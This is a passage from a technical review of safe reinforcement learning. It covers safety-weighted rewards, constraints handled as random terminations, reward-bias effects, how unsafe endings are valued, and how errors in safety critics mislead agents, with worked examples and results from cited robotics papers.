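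Dividing by the largest recent excess lets constraints in different units share one formula. It also punishes the same excess more as the robot improves, because the worst violations become smaller. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026), which applies CaT to the capture of tumbling objects, explains why the formula takes a maximum. With a sum, several violations at once would produce an overwhelming signal, and anyone who added a constraint would have to retune the others. With a maximum, however, a robot already breaking one limit badly gets no further penalty for breaking another mildly.

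### Walking robots

Chane-Sane and colleagues tested CaT on a light four-legged robot, Solo-12, with more than 60 constraints. In simulation on flat ground, CaT earned an average reward of 682.9 over four training runs and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. Their reproduction of an earlier penalty-based method earned 593.2 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. Ending the run at any violation earned 0, and so did a version of CaT with every $p_i$ set to 1. SCPO has the same problem when its safety probability is 0 everywhere. CaT solves it by making most terminations unlikely rather than by adding a cost term.

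They then ran the trained policies on the real robot, which had to cross an obstacle course. One version of CaT rewarded the robot for moving at the commanded speed. Another treated any large deviation from this speed as one more constraint. The table gives the success rates over 40 attempts per obstacle.

| | Speed as a reward | Speed as a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs, from the front | 100% | 97.5% |
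| Stairs, sideways | 42.5% | 85% |
| Slope | 97.5% | 95% |
| Platform as high as the robot's body | 77.5% | 85% |
| Average | 79.4% | 90.6% |
| Time above the torque limit | 0.5% | 1.7% |

The version with speed as a reward often would not walk over the stairs sideways. Chane-Sane and colleagues suspect that the other version explored more unsafe movements during training, which would explain both its higher success rate and its more frequent violations. The choice of constraints mattered more than the choice between these two versions. Some constraints only concern style, such as keeping the body level, and normally apply only on flat ground. When they applied everywhere, the average success rate fell to 34.4%, because the robot can't climb onto a platform without tilting its body.

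Other robotics researchers have since adopted the method. *SoloParkour* (2024) uses it for a walking robot that navigates by vision, and *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) uses it for robots that walk and handle objects. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot with an arm in simulated lunar gravity. The robot brought its gripper to within 3.22 centimetres and 6.83 degrees of the target on average. It broke none of the constraints with $p_i = 1$, and it violated the others for up to ten times less time than a robot trained without constraints. The researchers had to write every secondary goal, such as saving power, as a bonus instead of a deduction, because the factor $1-\delta$ shrinks deductions when the robot breaks a constraint.

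### What random termination constrains

Chane-Sane and colleagues chose their termination formula for its simplicity and left a more principled choice to later work. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, ask which constrained problem such a method solves. Let $\alpha = 1-\delta$ be the probability that an action does not terminate the run. Separately, suppose the run has a probability $1-\gamma$ of ending after each step, as in the earlier interpretation of discounting. The constraint then requires the probability of reaching this random end without a termination to be at least $\rho$.

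Milosevic and colleagues prove that for a fixed Lagrange multiplier $\eta$, the agent only has to maximize the same kind of return with the reward $\alpha(r+\eta)$. The multiplier thus becomes a constant bonus for every step the agent survives. This explains why the method often works without adjusting a multiplier. Rewards that already contain a constant, such as 1 minus the effort, include an incentive to survive. Whether that incentive is large enough to reach a given $\rho$ depends on the task, and if it isn't, the algorithm has to adjust $\eta$.

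In general, the method can't enforce a budget for total cost. Suppose $\alpha = e^{-c}$, so a run with a total cost of $G$ continues to its end with probability $e^{-G}$. Two policies have no cost in half their runs, but in the other half the first has a cost of 10 and the second a cost of 1,000. Both have a survival probability of about 0.5, but their average costs are 5 and 500. Once a run is almost certain to have ended, further cost barely changes the survival probability. Milosevic and colleagues prove that the average cost can grow without limit while the survival probability stays the same.

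The two kinds of limit coincide if the total cost follows an exponential distribution. With $\alpha = e^{-\lambda c}$, an average cost of at most $d$ is then equivalent to a survival probability of at least $1/(1+\lambda d)$. For a budget of 25 and $\lambda = 0.04$, the required probability is 0.5. A designer can check how closely a trained policy's total costs follow this distribution by recording them over many runs.

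Milosevic and colleagues expect the method to suit limits that apply at every moment. In their main test, a simulated human body with 90 muscles had to learn to walk within such limits on speed, joint torque, muscle use and the force of its feet on the ground. Their best policy walked as realistically as the best one from an established method for this simulator, and took 21 million training steps to reach instead of 90 million. A budget would make little sense here because the body can't save unused joint torque for later. An electric car with a limited charge does need a budget, so its state would have to include the accumulated cost, as in SCPO.

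## Negative rewards and the choice of zero

Multiplying by a safety probability discourages danger only if the reward is positive. If an action has a reward of −10 and a safety probability of 0.2, its weighted reward is −2, while a fully safe action with the same reward has a weighted reward of −10. The agent therefore does better by choosing the dangerous action. Raising the safety probability to a higher power makes this worse, and with an exponent of $k = 4$ the dangerous action's weighted reward is only −0.016.

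Negative rewards are common because designers often deduct a point per step to make an agent finish quickly. Nangue Tasse and colleagues give an example in which an agent can take one step to an unsafe state, where the run ends, or two steps to the goal. Every step has a reward of −1, including the one into the unsafe state. Even without weighting, the best policy is to enter the unsafe state, since the total reward is −1 rather than −2. A designer can correct this by lowering the reward for the unsafe step below −2. With weighting, this correction has no effect, because the unsafe step has a safety probability of 0, and multiplying even a reward of −1,000 by 0 gives 0.

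The identity behind SCPO still holds for negative rewards, but the objective gives every unsafe run a return of zero. If all safe runs have negative returns, unsafe runs score best. Mhamed and Gu therefore assume that rewards are never negative. Their statement that a larger exponent can only lower a policy's value depends on this assumption, and the inequality reverses for negative rewards.

SCPO's cost term can offset the effect if $\beta$ is large enough, but the designer then again has to choose a penalty. If the dangerous action in the first example also has a cost of 1, its value at $k = 1$ is $-2 - 0.8\beta$, which is worse than −10 only when $\beta$ is above 10.

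### Adding a constant to every reward

To avoid this, SCPO adds a constant $b$, called the reward bias, that is large enough that $r + b$ is never negative. The smallest such constant is slightly too small. With $b = 10$, the safe and the dangerous action in the first example both have a weighted reward of 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. With $b = 15$, the safe action has a weighted reward of 5 and the dangerous action has 1.

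Mhamed and Gu introduce the bias in one sentence, as an implementation detail, but adding a constant to remove negative rewards also affects how much risk the agent takes. In the choice between a reward of 200 with a 50% risk and a safe reward of 20, the agent chooses the risky action at $k = 1$ without a bias. With a bias $b$, it compares $(200 + b) \times 0.5$ with $20 + b$, and chooses the safe action for any $b$ above 160. This threshold falls to 40 at $k = 2$ and to about 6 at $k = 3$.

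For $k = 1$, a line of algebra shows what the constant does:

$$(r+b)\,q = r\,q + b - b\,(1-q).$$

The middle term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice. The last term is a penalty of $b$ multiplied by the probability of a violation, so adding the bias has the same effect as adding a fixed penalty for failure to the weighting. As $b$ grows, the differences between the original rewards matter less, and in the limit the agent only maximizes its probability of staying safe.

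By SCPO's identity, with no discount and $k = 1$, a constant $b$ in each of 250 steps adds up to $250\,b$ times the probability of a safe run. The bias of 1.5 on the Circle task would then act like a penalty of 375 for an unsafe run, and the bias of 0.1 on Reach like a penalty of 25. These figures are rough because SCPO used larger exponents on both tasks. Circle and Reach had no cost term, but the bias still penalized failure, so their results don't test the multiplication alone.

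Adding the constant can also change which plan is best when the agent can influence how long a run lasts. Suppose the household robot gets a reward of −1 per step and a further 10 for reaching the dock. Docking after five steps gives a total of 5, and driving around an empty part of the room for 50 steps gives −50. A bias of 2 changes the reward per step to +1. Docking then gives 15 and driving around gives 50, so the robot has a reason never to dock. The safety critic can't correct this, because both plans are safe.

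Researchers met the same problem in adversarial imitation learning, where a network called the discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that an action came from an expert, and the agent's reward depends on $D$. One common reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is never negative, and *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) describes agents that keep collecting it without attempting the task. Another, $\log D$, is never positive, which gives the agent a reason to end the run as early as possible. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these effects survival bias and termination bias. It traces both to the fact that the agent receives nothing after a run ends, which amounts to a reward of zero for every remaining step. Ending the run therefore lowers the agent's total reward if the remaining rewards would have been positive, and raises it if they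 would have been negative.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* removes the bias by learning a reward for the state after the end of a run. In the docking example, the designer could instead keep adding the constant after the robot has docked, until step 50. Docking is then worth $5 + 100 = 105$ and driving around is worth $-50 + 100 = 50$. The difference is 55, as it was without the constant. According to the later paper, a single reward for all endings does not work when only some of them complete the task. If a run can end in either docking or a crash, the designer must therefore keep adding the constant only after a safe ending. The issue mostly does not arise in SCPO's ball tasks because nearly all their runs have the same length.

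### Subtracting the lowest value

Bührer and colleagues shift the scale of their predicted returns before multiplying and shift it back afterwards. If $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest value that the reward critic gives to any state and action, their full formula is

$$Q_{\text{mult}} = (\hat Q_R - Q_{\min})\,(1 - Q_{\text{risk}}) + Q_{\min}.$$

Suppose the lowest value is −100 and an action has a predicted return of −40 and a safety probability of 0.5. Multiplying the return by the probability gives −20, which makes the risky action look better than a safe one with the same return. The shifted formula gives $60 \times 0.5 - 100 = -70$, which makes it look worse.

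Rearranging the formula gives $q\,\hat Q_R + (1-q)\,Q_{\min}$, a weighted average in which a safe run earns the predicted return and an unsafe run earns the lowest value on the scale. A fully safe action keeps its original value, so unlike SCPO's bias, the shift gives the agent no bonus for prolonging a safe run. Adding the minimum back does not change the ranking of actions in a state, but it matters for PPO's one-step comparison. That comparison combines the weighted values with an unweighted reward, so both must be on the same scale.

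The lowest value is not always low enough to deter the agent. In the choice between 200 and 20, the lowest value is 20, the value of the safe action itself. The risky action is then worth $180 \times 0.5 + 20 = 110$. It would win at any safety probability above zero, because a violation is valued the same as the safe action. Under the plain product, the safe action wins once the safety probability of the risky one falls below 0.1. The shift works well when the environment contains outcomes much worse than the ones the agent is choosing between, but the method does not ensure that such outcomes exist.

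The minimum is also an estimate, and a single bad estimate among many can change it. If the reward critic wrongly assigns −200 to one state, even one the agent may never visit, the value of the risky action in the earlier example drops from −70 to −120, while the values of fully safe actions stay the same. The agent therefore becomes more cautious everywhere.

### Weights below zero

Zhang and Guo's weight has the opposite problem. It is negative when the expected total cost is above the budget, so it turns a negative reward into a bonus for doing badly at the task. This bonus grows as the expected cost rises further above the budget. With a base of 3 and a budget of 25, a reward of −1 counts as +2 at an expected total cost of 26 and as +242 at 30.

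The policy update makes this worse. Part of it changes the policy according to how the predicted cost affects the weight. This part lowers the predicted cost when the reward is positive but raises it when the reward is negative, even while the agent is still within budget, because a smaller weight makes the negative reward count for less.

Zhang and Guo describe the weight as multiplying "the original positive reward" and don't discuss negative rewards. However, the *Safety Gym* tasks in their experiments give a positive reward for moving towards a goal and a negative reward for moving away from it. The measured costs still stayed close to the limit. A robot that makes progress earns mostly positive rewards, which probably kept the flaw from dominating. The simple rule that the weight is meant to approximate doesn't have the flaw, because it replaces the reward instead of multiplying it.

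Honari and colleagues use a separate factor for negative rewards. A factor of $2 - q$, for instance, would turn a reward of −10 at a safety probability of 0.2 into −18, so the penalty grows as the probability of staying safe falls. A reward of zero still gives no protection, because multiplying it by any factor leaves it at zero.

### What an unsafe ending is worth

All these formulas assign a value to failure. If $V$ is the return of a safe run and $z$ the value that the method gives to an unsafe one, an action is worth

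$$q\,V + (1-q)\,z.$$

The plain product sets $z$ to 0. For a single choice with $k = 1$, SCPO's bias sets it to $-b$, and the method of Bührer and colleagues sets it to the lowest predicted return. Cancelling the reward of an unsafe run means replacing it with zero, and whether this penalizes the agent depends on the return of the safe alternative. If that return is 20, the agent gets 20 less than it would have by staying safe, but if the safe alternative is a nine-step detour at −1 per step, it gets 9 more.

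*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves an extreme version of this for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximizing agent. For this agent, dying is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of zero forever. If all rewards lie between −1 and 0, a version of the agent with knowledge of its environment will seek death.

Van Havermaet, Khaluf and Simoens (2021) show in *No More Hand-Tuning Rewards* that the choice of $z$ still matters when there is an explicit limit on the probability of failure. In their example, an agent crosses a grid with a reward of −1 per step, some squares can end the run in an unsafe state, and the limit allows up to 90% of runs to fail. They compare three routes, all within the limit. The failure rates in the table follow from the returns they report.

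| Route | Failure rate | Return if an unsafe ending pays 0 | If it pays −10 | If it pays −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 87.5% | −3 | −11.75 | −90.5 |
| Moderate | 10% | −3.8 | −4.8 | −13.8 |
| Cautious | 0% | −8 | −8 | −8 |

Van Havermaet and colleagues consider the moderate route correct because it is the shortest route to the goal that stays within the limit. The agent takes it only at −10. At 0 it takes the reckless route and fails nearly as often as the limit allows, because failing ends the deductions. At −100 it takes the long detour. They say that −10 had to be chosen carefully, but by the figures in the table any value between about −1 and −42 would work. Their main point still holds, because calculating that range requires each route's length and failure rate, which nobody knows before training.

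They found the same pattern in two simulated navigation tasks, where the reward was the negative distance to the goal. In one task, an unsafe ending was worth 0, and Constrained Policy Optimization learned to take as much risk as it could. In the other, they set the value of an unsafe ending to −500 and then −5,000. The agent mostly avoided the dangerous areas at −500. At −5,000 it took a longer path and avoided them entirely, even though the limit allowed 80% of runs to fail.

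Their own method, Masked Constrained Policy Optimization, removes $z$ from the objective. It ignores the reward for entering an unsafe state. Setting that reward to zero instead would not work, because zero is itself a choice of $z$. The method also trains its predictions of future reward only on runs that are still safe at the step in question. In the first task, the masked agent's path was shorter and less risky than the unmasked agent's. In the second, the masked agent's path was equally good at −500 and −5,000.

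The weighted return is, in effect, the average return of safe runs multiplied by the probability of a safe run. Masking aims to maximize only the first factor, so adding a constant to every run's return no longer affects the choice between policies. The drawback, which weighting doesn't have, is that the danger no longer affects that choice either, as long as the agent stays within the limit. In a foraging task where the most valuable item, worth 100, ended the run half the time, the masked agent went for higher rewards than the unmasked one. Van Havermaet and colleagues intended this and recommend the method for machines that are cheap to replace. It suits a designer who knows the acceptable failure rate and doesn't want the agent to do the task less well in order to fail less often than that.

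A designer who does want each failure to count has to choose $z$, and can let the algorithm derive it from the returns it observes. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) does this with the same kind of penalty as in 2023, the difference between the agent's highest and lowest value estimates. This penalty can be too small when all values are negative. If they lie between −120 and −100, the penalty is 20, and an agent that ends its run unsafely at −20 does better than one that continues. The 2023 version of the algorithm avoids this by starting its running estimates of both the highest and lowest values at 0. The highest estimate then never drops below 0, so the penalty is 120 and ending the run unsafely is no better than continuing.

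## What happens when the safety estimate is wrong

The calculations so far mostly assume the safety probability is known, but a critic only estimates it. The critic makes a false safe error when it rates an action safer than it is, and a false alarm when it rates an action more dangerous than it is. Either error can lead a safety-weighted agent to choose the dangerous action.

### Two errors with the same result

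An exponent of $k = 4$ is enough to make the agent choose a fully safe reward of 20 over a reward of 200 with a safety probability of 0.5. But if the critic's estimate $\hat q$ of that probability is above 0.56, an error of little more than 0.06, the risky action's weighted reward $200\,\hat q^4$ exceeds 20 and the agent takes it. At $k = 8$, the estimate would have to be above 0.75.

The agent can also choose the risky action because the critic rates the safe action too low. If the critic gives the safe action, which never fails, a rating of 0.6 instead of 1 at $k = 8$, that action's weighted reward is 0.34, compared with 0.78 for the risky action. The agent then picks the risky action and fails half the time.

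One condition covers both cases. With $\hat q_1$ and $r_1$ for the risky action and $\hat q_2$ and $r_2$ for the safe one, the agent takes the risk if

$$\frac{\hat q_1}{\hat q_2} > \Big(\frac{r_2}{r_1}\Big)^{1/k}.$$

| Exponent $k$ | Risky action wins if the critic rates it above | Or if the critic rates the safe action below |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.87 | 0.58 |

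The safety estimates for two actions affect their ranking only through the ratio between them. If the critic's estimates are all 30% too low, the ranking doesn't change, but an error in the estimate for a single action can reverse it.

### How the exponent magnifies errors

In this example a larger exponent tolerates larger errors, because the two actions really do differ a great deal in safety and the exponent magnifies that difference. It magnifies errors as well. If an estimate is off by a small fraction $e$, then

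$$\big(q\,(1+e)\big)^k \approx q^k\,(1 + k\,e).$$

An estimate that is 5% too low reduces the weight by 19% at $k = 4$ and by 34% at $k = 8$. This does the most harm when the actions are equally safe, because the exponent then magnifies only the error. Suppose two fully safe actions earn 24 and 20, and the critic rates the better one 0.95 instead of 1. At $k = 1$ its weighted reward is 22.8, so the agent still chooses it. At $k = 4$ its weighted reward is only 19.5, so the agent chooses the other action and gives up a sixth of its reward for no gain in safety.

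Errors that average zero can also favour the risky action. The critic can't rate a fully safe action above 1, so it can only underestimate that action's safety. For the risky action, an overestimate raises $q^k$ by more than an equal underestimate lowers it. Suppose each estimate is equally likely to be 0.15 too high or 0.15 too low, with a cap at 1. At $k = 4$, the average weighted reward of the risky action rises from 12.5 to 19.4, and that of the safe action falls from 20 to 15.2. An agent that learns from these averages chooses the risky action. At $k = 8$, it would still choose the safe action, which averages 12.7 compared with 3.2 for the risky one.

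On long tasks, small errors also accumulate from step to step. Suppose a robot works for 250 steps, with an unavoidable 1 in 1,000 risk of a violation at each step. At the start, its probability of staying safe is 0.78. A critic that in effect doubles the risk per step would estimate it at 0.61. At $k = 4$, this error lowers the weight on the first reward from 0.37 to 0.14.

Such a job has a low weighted return at high exponents even when the safety estimate is accurate. If the job gives a reward of 1 per step, its weighted return is 195 at $k = 1$, 137 at $k = 4$ and 92 at $k = 8$. A perfectly safe job that gives a reward of 0.6 per step has a return of 150 at every exponent, so the robot switches to it at some exponent between 1 and 4. A designer who raised the exponent to deter reckless actions may not have wanted the robot to avoid the first job too.

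### Where the errors come from

Violations are often too rare for the critic to learn from. At the railway crossing, where each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 risk of a collision, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 attempts produce none, and the training data then contains no evidence that crossing is dangerous. It takes about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one collision.

In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) trained agents on simulated navigation tasks in which costs are rare. The agents learned off-policy, meaning from stored experience that came mostly from earlier versions of the policy. Early in training the critics underestimated future cost, and the agents exceeded the cost limit both in training and in tests. Changing how the agents explored made little difference, and Li, Kooij and Spaan conclude that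 the underestimation is the main obstacle in tasks with rare costs.

The critic also has to judge states and actions unlike those in its data. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that stored data make this problem worse because the current policy behaves differently from the policies that collected them. An agent that learns only from a fixed dataset can't try an action to see what happens. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) warns that cost estimates can also be too low in this setting.

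Other errors arise because the critic lacks information about the past. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses a maze in which the agent starts with 25 health points, loses 1 for every step inside a trap, and dies at 0. A critic given only the agent's position would raise a false alarm when the agent had 25 points left and wrongly rate it safe when it had 1, however much data the critic had.

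SCPO solves this by adding the accumulated cost to the state, which works when the designer knows the cost. Low and Kumar handle unknown constraints by learning a summary of the trajectory from safety labels, both in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) and in their later method, TraCeS. A policy that did not receive this summary could not fully comply with the constraint, even though the safety model had access to the history.

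### Why the policy finds the false safes

A policy that picks the action with the lowest estimated cost tends to pick one whose cost is underestimated. Suppose three actions all have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 8 or 12. Each estimate is right on average, but the lowest of the three is 8 in seven cases out of eight, so it averages 8.5, which is 1.5 below the true cost. The critic's training targets use the estimates for the actions the policy picks, so the underestimate spreads to earlier states.

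*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) checked whether this happens in practice. It compared the cost estimates of Constrained Policy Optimization and a Lagrangian method with the average cost over 1,000 runs of the current policy. The estimates were consistently too low during training across several tasks. Constrained Policy Optimization, like SCPO, learns only from the current policy's data, so fresh data alone don't prevent the problem. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports severe underestimation and poor constraint compliance in a Lagrangian version of SAC, which learns from stored data.

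These measurements concern expected cost, but the argument also applies to a safety probability. With a weighting, the agent favors actions that have both a high reward and a high safety estimate. Suppose it can choose among ten risky actions, which each earn 200 with a true safety probability of 0.5, and a safe action that earns 20. Suppose also that $k = 4$ and the critic has a 10% chance of rating any given risky action above 0.56. The chance that at least one of the ten beats the safe action is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. The agent then takes that action and fails half the time. Underestimating the other nine doesn't compensate, because the agent wasn't going to choose them.

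How quickly the policy finds an action wrongly rated as safe depends on the algorithm. SCPO calculates weights only for actions the agent has taken, so the agent has to try such an action first. In the SAC version of the method by Bührer and colleagues, the policy moves in whatever direction raises the product of the two critics' outputs, so it can move straight towards an error about an action the agent has never tried.

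Gao and colleagues note that overestimates of cost spread less than underestimates, because the policy avoids the actions that seem too costly. But overestimates can last longer, because an agent that avoids an action collects no evidence that the action is safe.

### Conservative safety critics

Bharadhwaj and colleagues proposed a critic that overestimates danger on purpose. They adapted conservative Q-learning, a method that makes an agent distrust high value estimates for actions absent from its data, and reversed its direction so that it raises estimates of danger. The critic's loss is

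$$\alpha\Big(E_{a \sim \text{data}}\big[\hat Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\big] - E_{a \sim \pi}\big[\hat Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,E\Big[\big(\hat Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) - y\big)^2\Big].$$

The last term is the usual squared error against the target $y$. The terms before it, weighted by $\alpha$, raise the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose and lower it for actions in the recorded data. If the policy behaves as it did in the data, these two terms cancel. If it now favours actions that aren't in the data, the critic rates those actions as more dangerous. This counteracts the policy's tendency to choose unsafe actions that the critic wrongly rates as safe.

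The safety estimate has two uses. While the agent acts, the estimate filters its actions, as in SQRL. The agent draws up to 100 actions from the policy and, if none passes the filter, takes the least risky one. During training, the same critic supplies a Lagrangian constraint on the probability of failure.

With high probability, according to their main theorem, the failure probability after each policy update is at most

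$$\chi + \zeta + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\frac{\epsilon_C\,\gamma\,\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma} - \Delta\Big).$$

Here $\chi$ is the permitted failure probability, $\zeta$ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and $\delta$ limits how far one update may change the policy. An action's risk advantage is its risk compared with the average in that state. $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic overstates this advantage for the policy's actions, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average risk advantage. Overestimating helps because $\Delta$ is subtracted.

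The formula gives a weak guarantee. With the experimental settings $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the fraction inside the brackets is about $14\,\epsilon_C$, and $\Delta$ must be larger than that to offset it. In the worst case that Bharadhwaj and colleagues allow for, $\epsilon_C = 2$, so $\Delta$ would have to be above 28. But the risk estimates lie between 0 and 1, so $\Delta$ can't exceed 2. The bound is therefore useful only if each update changes the risk very little in every state.

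The experiments are more convincing. They covered five simulated tasks, including the trap maze, a robot arm that must push a block without toppling it, and a four-legged robot that must not fall. The permitted failure probability was 3%, and each method had four training runs. The conservative critic had fewer failures during training than Constrained Policy Optimization, an ensemble of 20 ordinary safety critics, and a fixed penalty of 10 per failure. Bharadhwaj and colleagues report up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task performance. Constrained Policy Optimization and the ensemble also got close to zero failures, but much later.

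When Bharadhwaj and colleagues lower the permitted failure probability, failures become rarer, but the agent takes longer to earn a given reward. Failures still occur when the permitted probability is zero, because the critic is inaccurate early in training and can only learn to recognize failure from examples. More overestimation doesn't solve this, because if the critic rated every action as too dangerous, no draw would pass the filter and the agent would stop acting. The limit of 100 draws keeps the agent acting, but Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that it also breaks the theoretical guarantee early in training.

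### Caution where the critic is uncertain

Later methods try to be cautious only where the critic is likely to be wrong. They commonly train several critics and use an upper confidence bound on cost, such as the average of the critics' estimates plus a multiple of their spread. Where the critics agree, the bound stays close to the average. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses such a bound in a Lagrangian method, and *Don't Trade Off Safety* uses one to learn from fixed datasets. The latter acknowledges that the bound rules out some acceptable policies.

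*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) measures uncertainty with a single critic. For each recorded action, the Uncertain Safety Critic (USC) calculates how much a small change in that example would alter the critic's parameters. A large effect means that few other examples support the estimate. Training is more conservative when the estimate is more uncertain, and the conservative term counts double if the predicted cost is above average. USC also adjusts the estimates for the most uncertain examples towards those for similar examples with low uncertainty.

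The printed loss raises the estimated cost of recorded actions and lowers that of randomly drawn ones, which is the opposite of what Bharadhwaj and colleagues do. Either the sign is a misprint or the method is conservative about recorded actions instead of unseen ones.

The table gives the average reward and cost that Bethell and colleagues measured with three kinds of critic, all in a Lagrangian constraint.

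| Task | Cost limit | Ordinary critic: reward, cost | Conservative critic: reward, cost | USC: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1 | 6.60, 1.02 | 6.56, 1.03 | 6.55, 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 5 | 7.54, 5.65 | 8.65, 5.28 | 8.84, 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5 | 5.12, 5.96 | 5.48, 5.57 | 6.38, 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 5 | 2.48, 4.04 | 6.45, 6.49 | 7.69, 6.32 |
| FetchReach | 5 | 1.98, 3.18 | −1.53, 3.91 | 3.92, 3.20 |
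| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 3.19, 0.32 | 4.13, 2.71 | 3.76, 0.20 |

USC earned the most reward of the three on four tasks, but its average cost was above the limit on four tasks. Bethell and colleagues report about 40% fewer safety violations. The only example they explain, CarButton1, compares USC with an unconstrained agent. The ordinary critic had a slightly lower cost than USC on that task.

The table also shows little of the excessive caution that USC is meant to correct. The conservative critic earned more reward than the ordinary one on four of the six tasks and had a higher cost on four. Many of these differences are smaller than the variation in the results.

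A separate test gives clearer evidence for USC. On CarGoal2, Bethell and colleagues compared each critic's map of predicted costs with a map of the true costs. The slope of the map determines which way the policy should move to reduce its cost. The error in that slope was 0.58 for the ordinary critic, 1.95 for the conservative one and 0.10 for USC. The conservative critic had the largest error even though it was the best at separating safe areas from unsafe ones.

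Gao and colleagues' method, MICE, relies on memory instead of a measure of uncertainty. It stores unsafe states the agent has visited and adds an artificial cost to states that resemble them. It raises this cost when the critic has underestimated the actual costs and lowers it when the critic has overestimated them. On eight simulated tasks with six training runs each, MICE reduced violations, and the critic's estimates were close to the true costs in the cases the researchers checked. When they replaced the artificial cost with a constant, a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, so raising every estimate doesn't reliably make the agent safer. The memory doesn't cover dangers the agent has never met. For uses such as driving, where unsafe experience is expensive, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing recordings.

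In COX-Q, the method of Li, Kooij and Spaan, each critic predicts a range of possible costs instead of an average. The algorithm pools the critics' predictions and discards the lowest. Discarding predictions could hold back learning on the navigation tasks with rare costs, so Li, Kooij and Spaan kept them all for those tasks and averaged the worst. The estimation error on these tasks approached zero during training, while the other off-policy methods were either too cautious or unstable. They admit that their measure of uncertainty has a weakness. All the critics learn from the same pool of predictions, so they may agree even in unfamiliar states, where disagreement would be a useful warning.

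Driving experiments with COX-Q show that an agent can be more cautious without being much safer. In 2,000 test runs of an overtaking task, COX-Q had 99 collisions and always finished within the 60 seconds allowed. An alternative with the same kind of critic but a different way of exploring had 97 collisions and ran out of time in 887 runs. These figures come from a single training run per method.

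### Would these remedies work with a weighting?

Bharadhwaj and colleagues used a filter and a Lagrangian constraint, and the other papers limited expected cost. None of them multiplied the reward by the critic's estimate. However, Zhang and Guo's looser starting budget, which counters false alarms early in training, did prove useful with a weighted reward. For SCPO, Mhamed and Gu suggest a critic that rates every state unsafe until there is evidence that it is safe.

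A pessimistic critic affects a weighting differently than a filter or a constraint. If the critic estimates every safety probability at 0.9 times its true value, a filter lets fewer actions through, and a Lagrangian method may raise its multiplier because the predicted cost exceeds the budget. In a weighting without a cost term, all rewards shrink by the same factor $0.9^k$, so the agent's choices stay the same.

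Pessimism about unfamiliar actions changes the agent's choice, but it helps only if the unfamiliar action is the dangerous one. Suppose the agent has often taken a risky action with a reward of 200 and hardly ever taken a safe one with a reward of 20. A pessimistic critic might give the safe action only a 0.7 probability of staying safe. At $k = 4$, the safe action's weighted reward drops to 4.8, compared with 12.5 for the risky action. A critic that starts out pessimistic about every action creates the same problem whenever the agent tries the risky action first.

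### The same error with a penalty and a filter

The next table shows the same estimates used in a weighting, a penalty and a filter. The penalty is 400 times the estimated probability of a violation. The filter blocks actions with an estimated risk above 10%, but if that would block both, it takes the less risky one. The numbers are the values of the risky and safe actions.

| Critic's estimates | Weighting, $k = 4$ | Weighting, $k = 8$ | Penalty | Filter |
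|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct (0.5 and 1) | 12.5 and 20: safe | 0.8 and 20: safe | 0 and 20: safe | safe |
| Risky action rated 0.6 | 25.9 and 20: risky | 3.4 and 20: safe | 40 and 20: risky | safe |
| Risky action rated 0.95 | 163 and 20: risky | 133 and 20: risky | 180 and 20: risky | risky |
| Safe action rated 0.8 | 12.5 and 8.2: risky | 0.8 and 3.4: safe | 0 and −60: risky | safe |

The filter handles moderate errors in the safety estimate best because it ignores the reward until an action has passed. If the estimate moderately overstates the safety of an unsafe action, the filter still blocks it, however high its reward. If a false alarm blocks both available actions, the agent still takes the less risky one. Close to the threshold, however, a small error decides whether the agent may take an action at all, while under a weighting the same error changes the action's value only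 slightly. If the filter blocks every useful action, the agent stays safe but doesn't complete its task.

A designer can also apply the penalty to actual violations instead of estimated ones. The agent then needs no safety critic, so a wrong safety estimate can't cancel the penalty, and the risky action is worth 0 on average. The ordinary critic still has to learn this value from experience, so rare violations remain a problem.

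A Lagrange multiplier can correct a biased critic if the algorithm adjusts it according to measured costs. If the critic's estimate is half the true cost, the multiplier keeps rising until the measured cost meets the budget. In Li, Kooij and Spaan's formulation, the multiplier depends on the critic's estimate, so an underestimate weakens both the constraint and the correction.

SCPO's exponent is fixed, so it doesn't respond to measured violations. Its cost term uses real costs but multiplies them by $1 - \hat q^k$, which shrinks when the critic overestimates safety. If the true safety probability is 0.5 and the critic estimates 0.9, this factor falls from 0.94 to 0.34 at $k = 4$. Once the run is over budget, the rule sets $q$ to 0, so any further cost counts in full.

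## Training the critic and the policy at the same time

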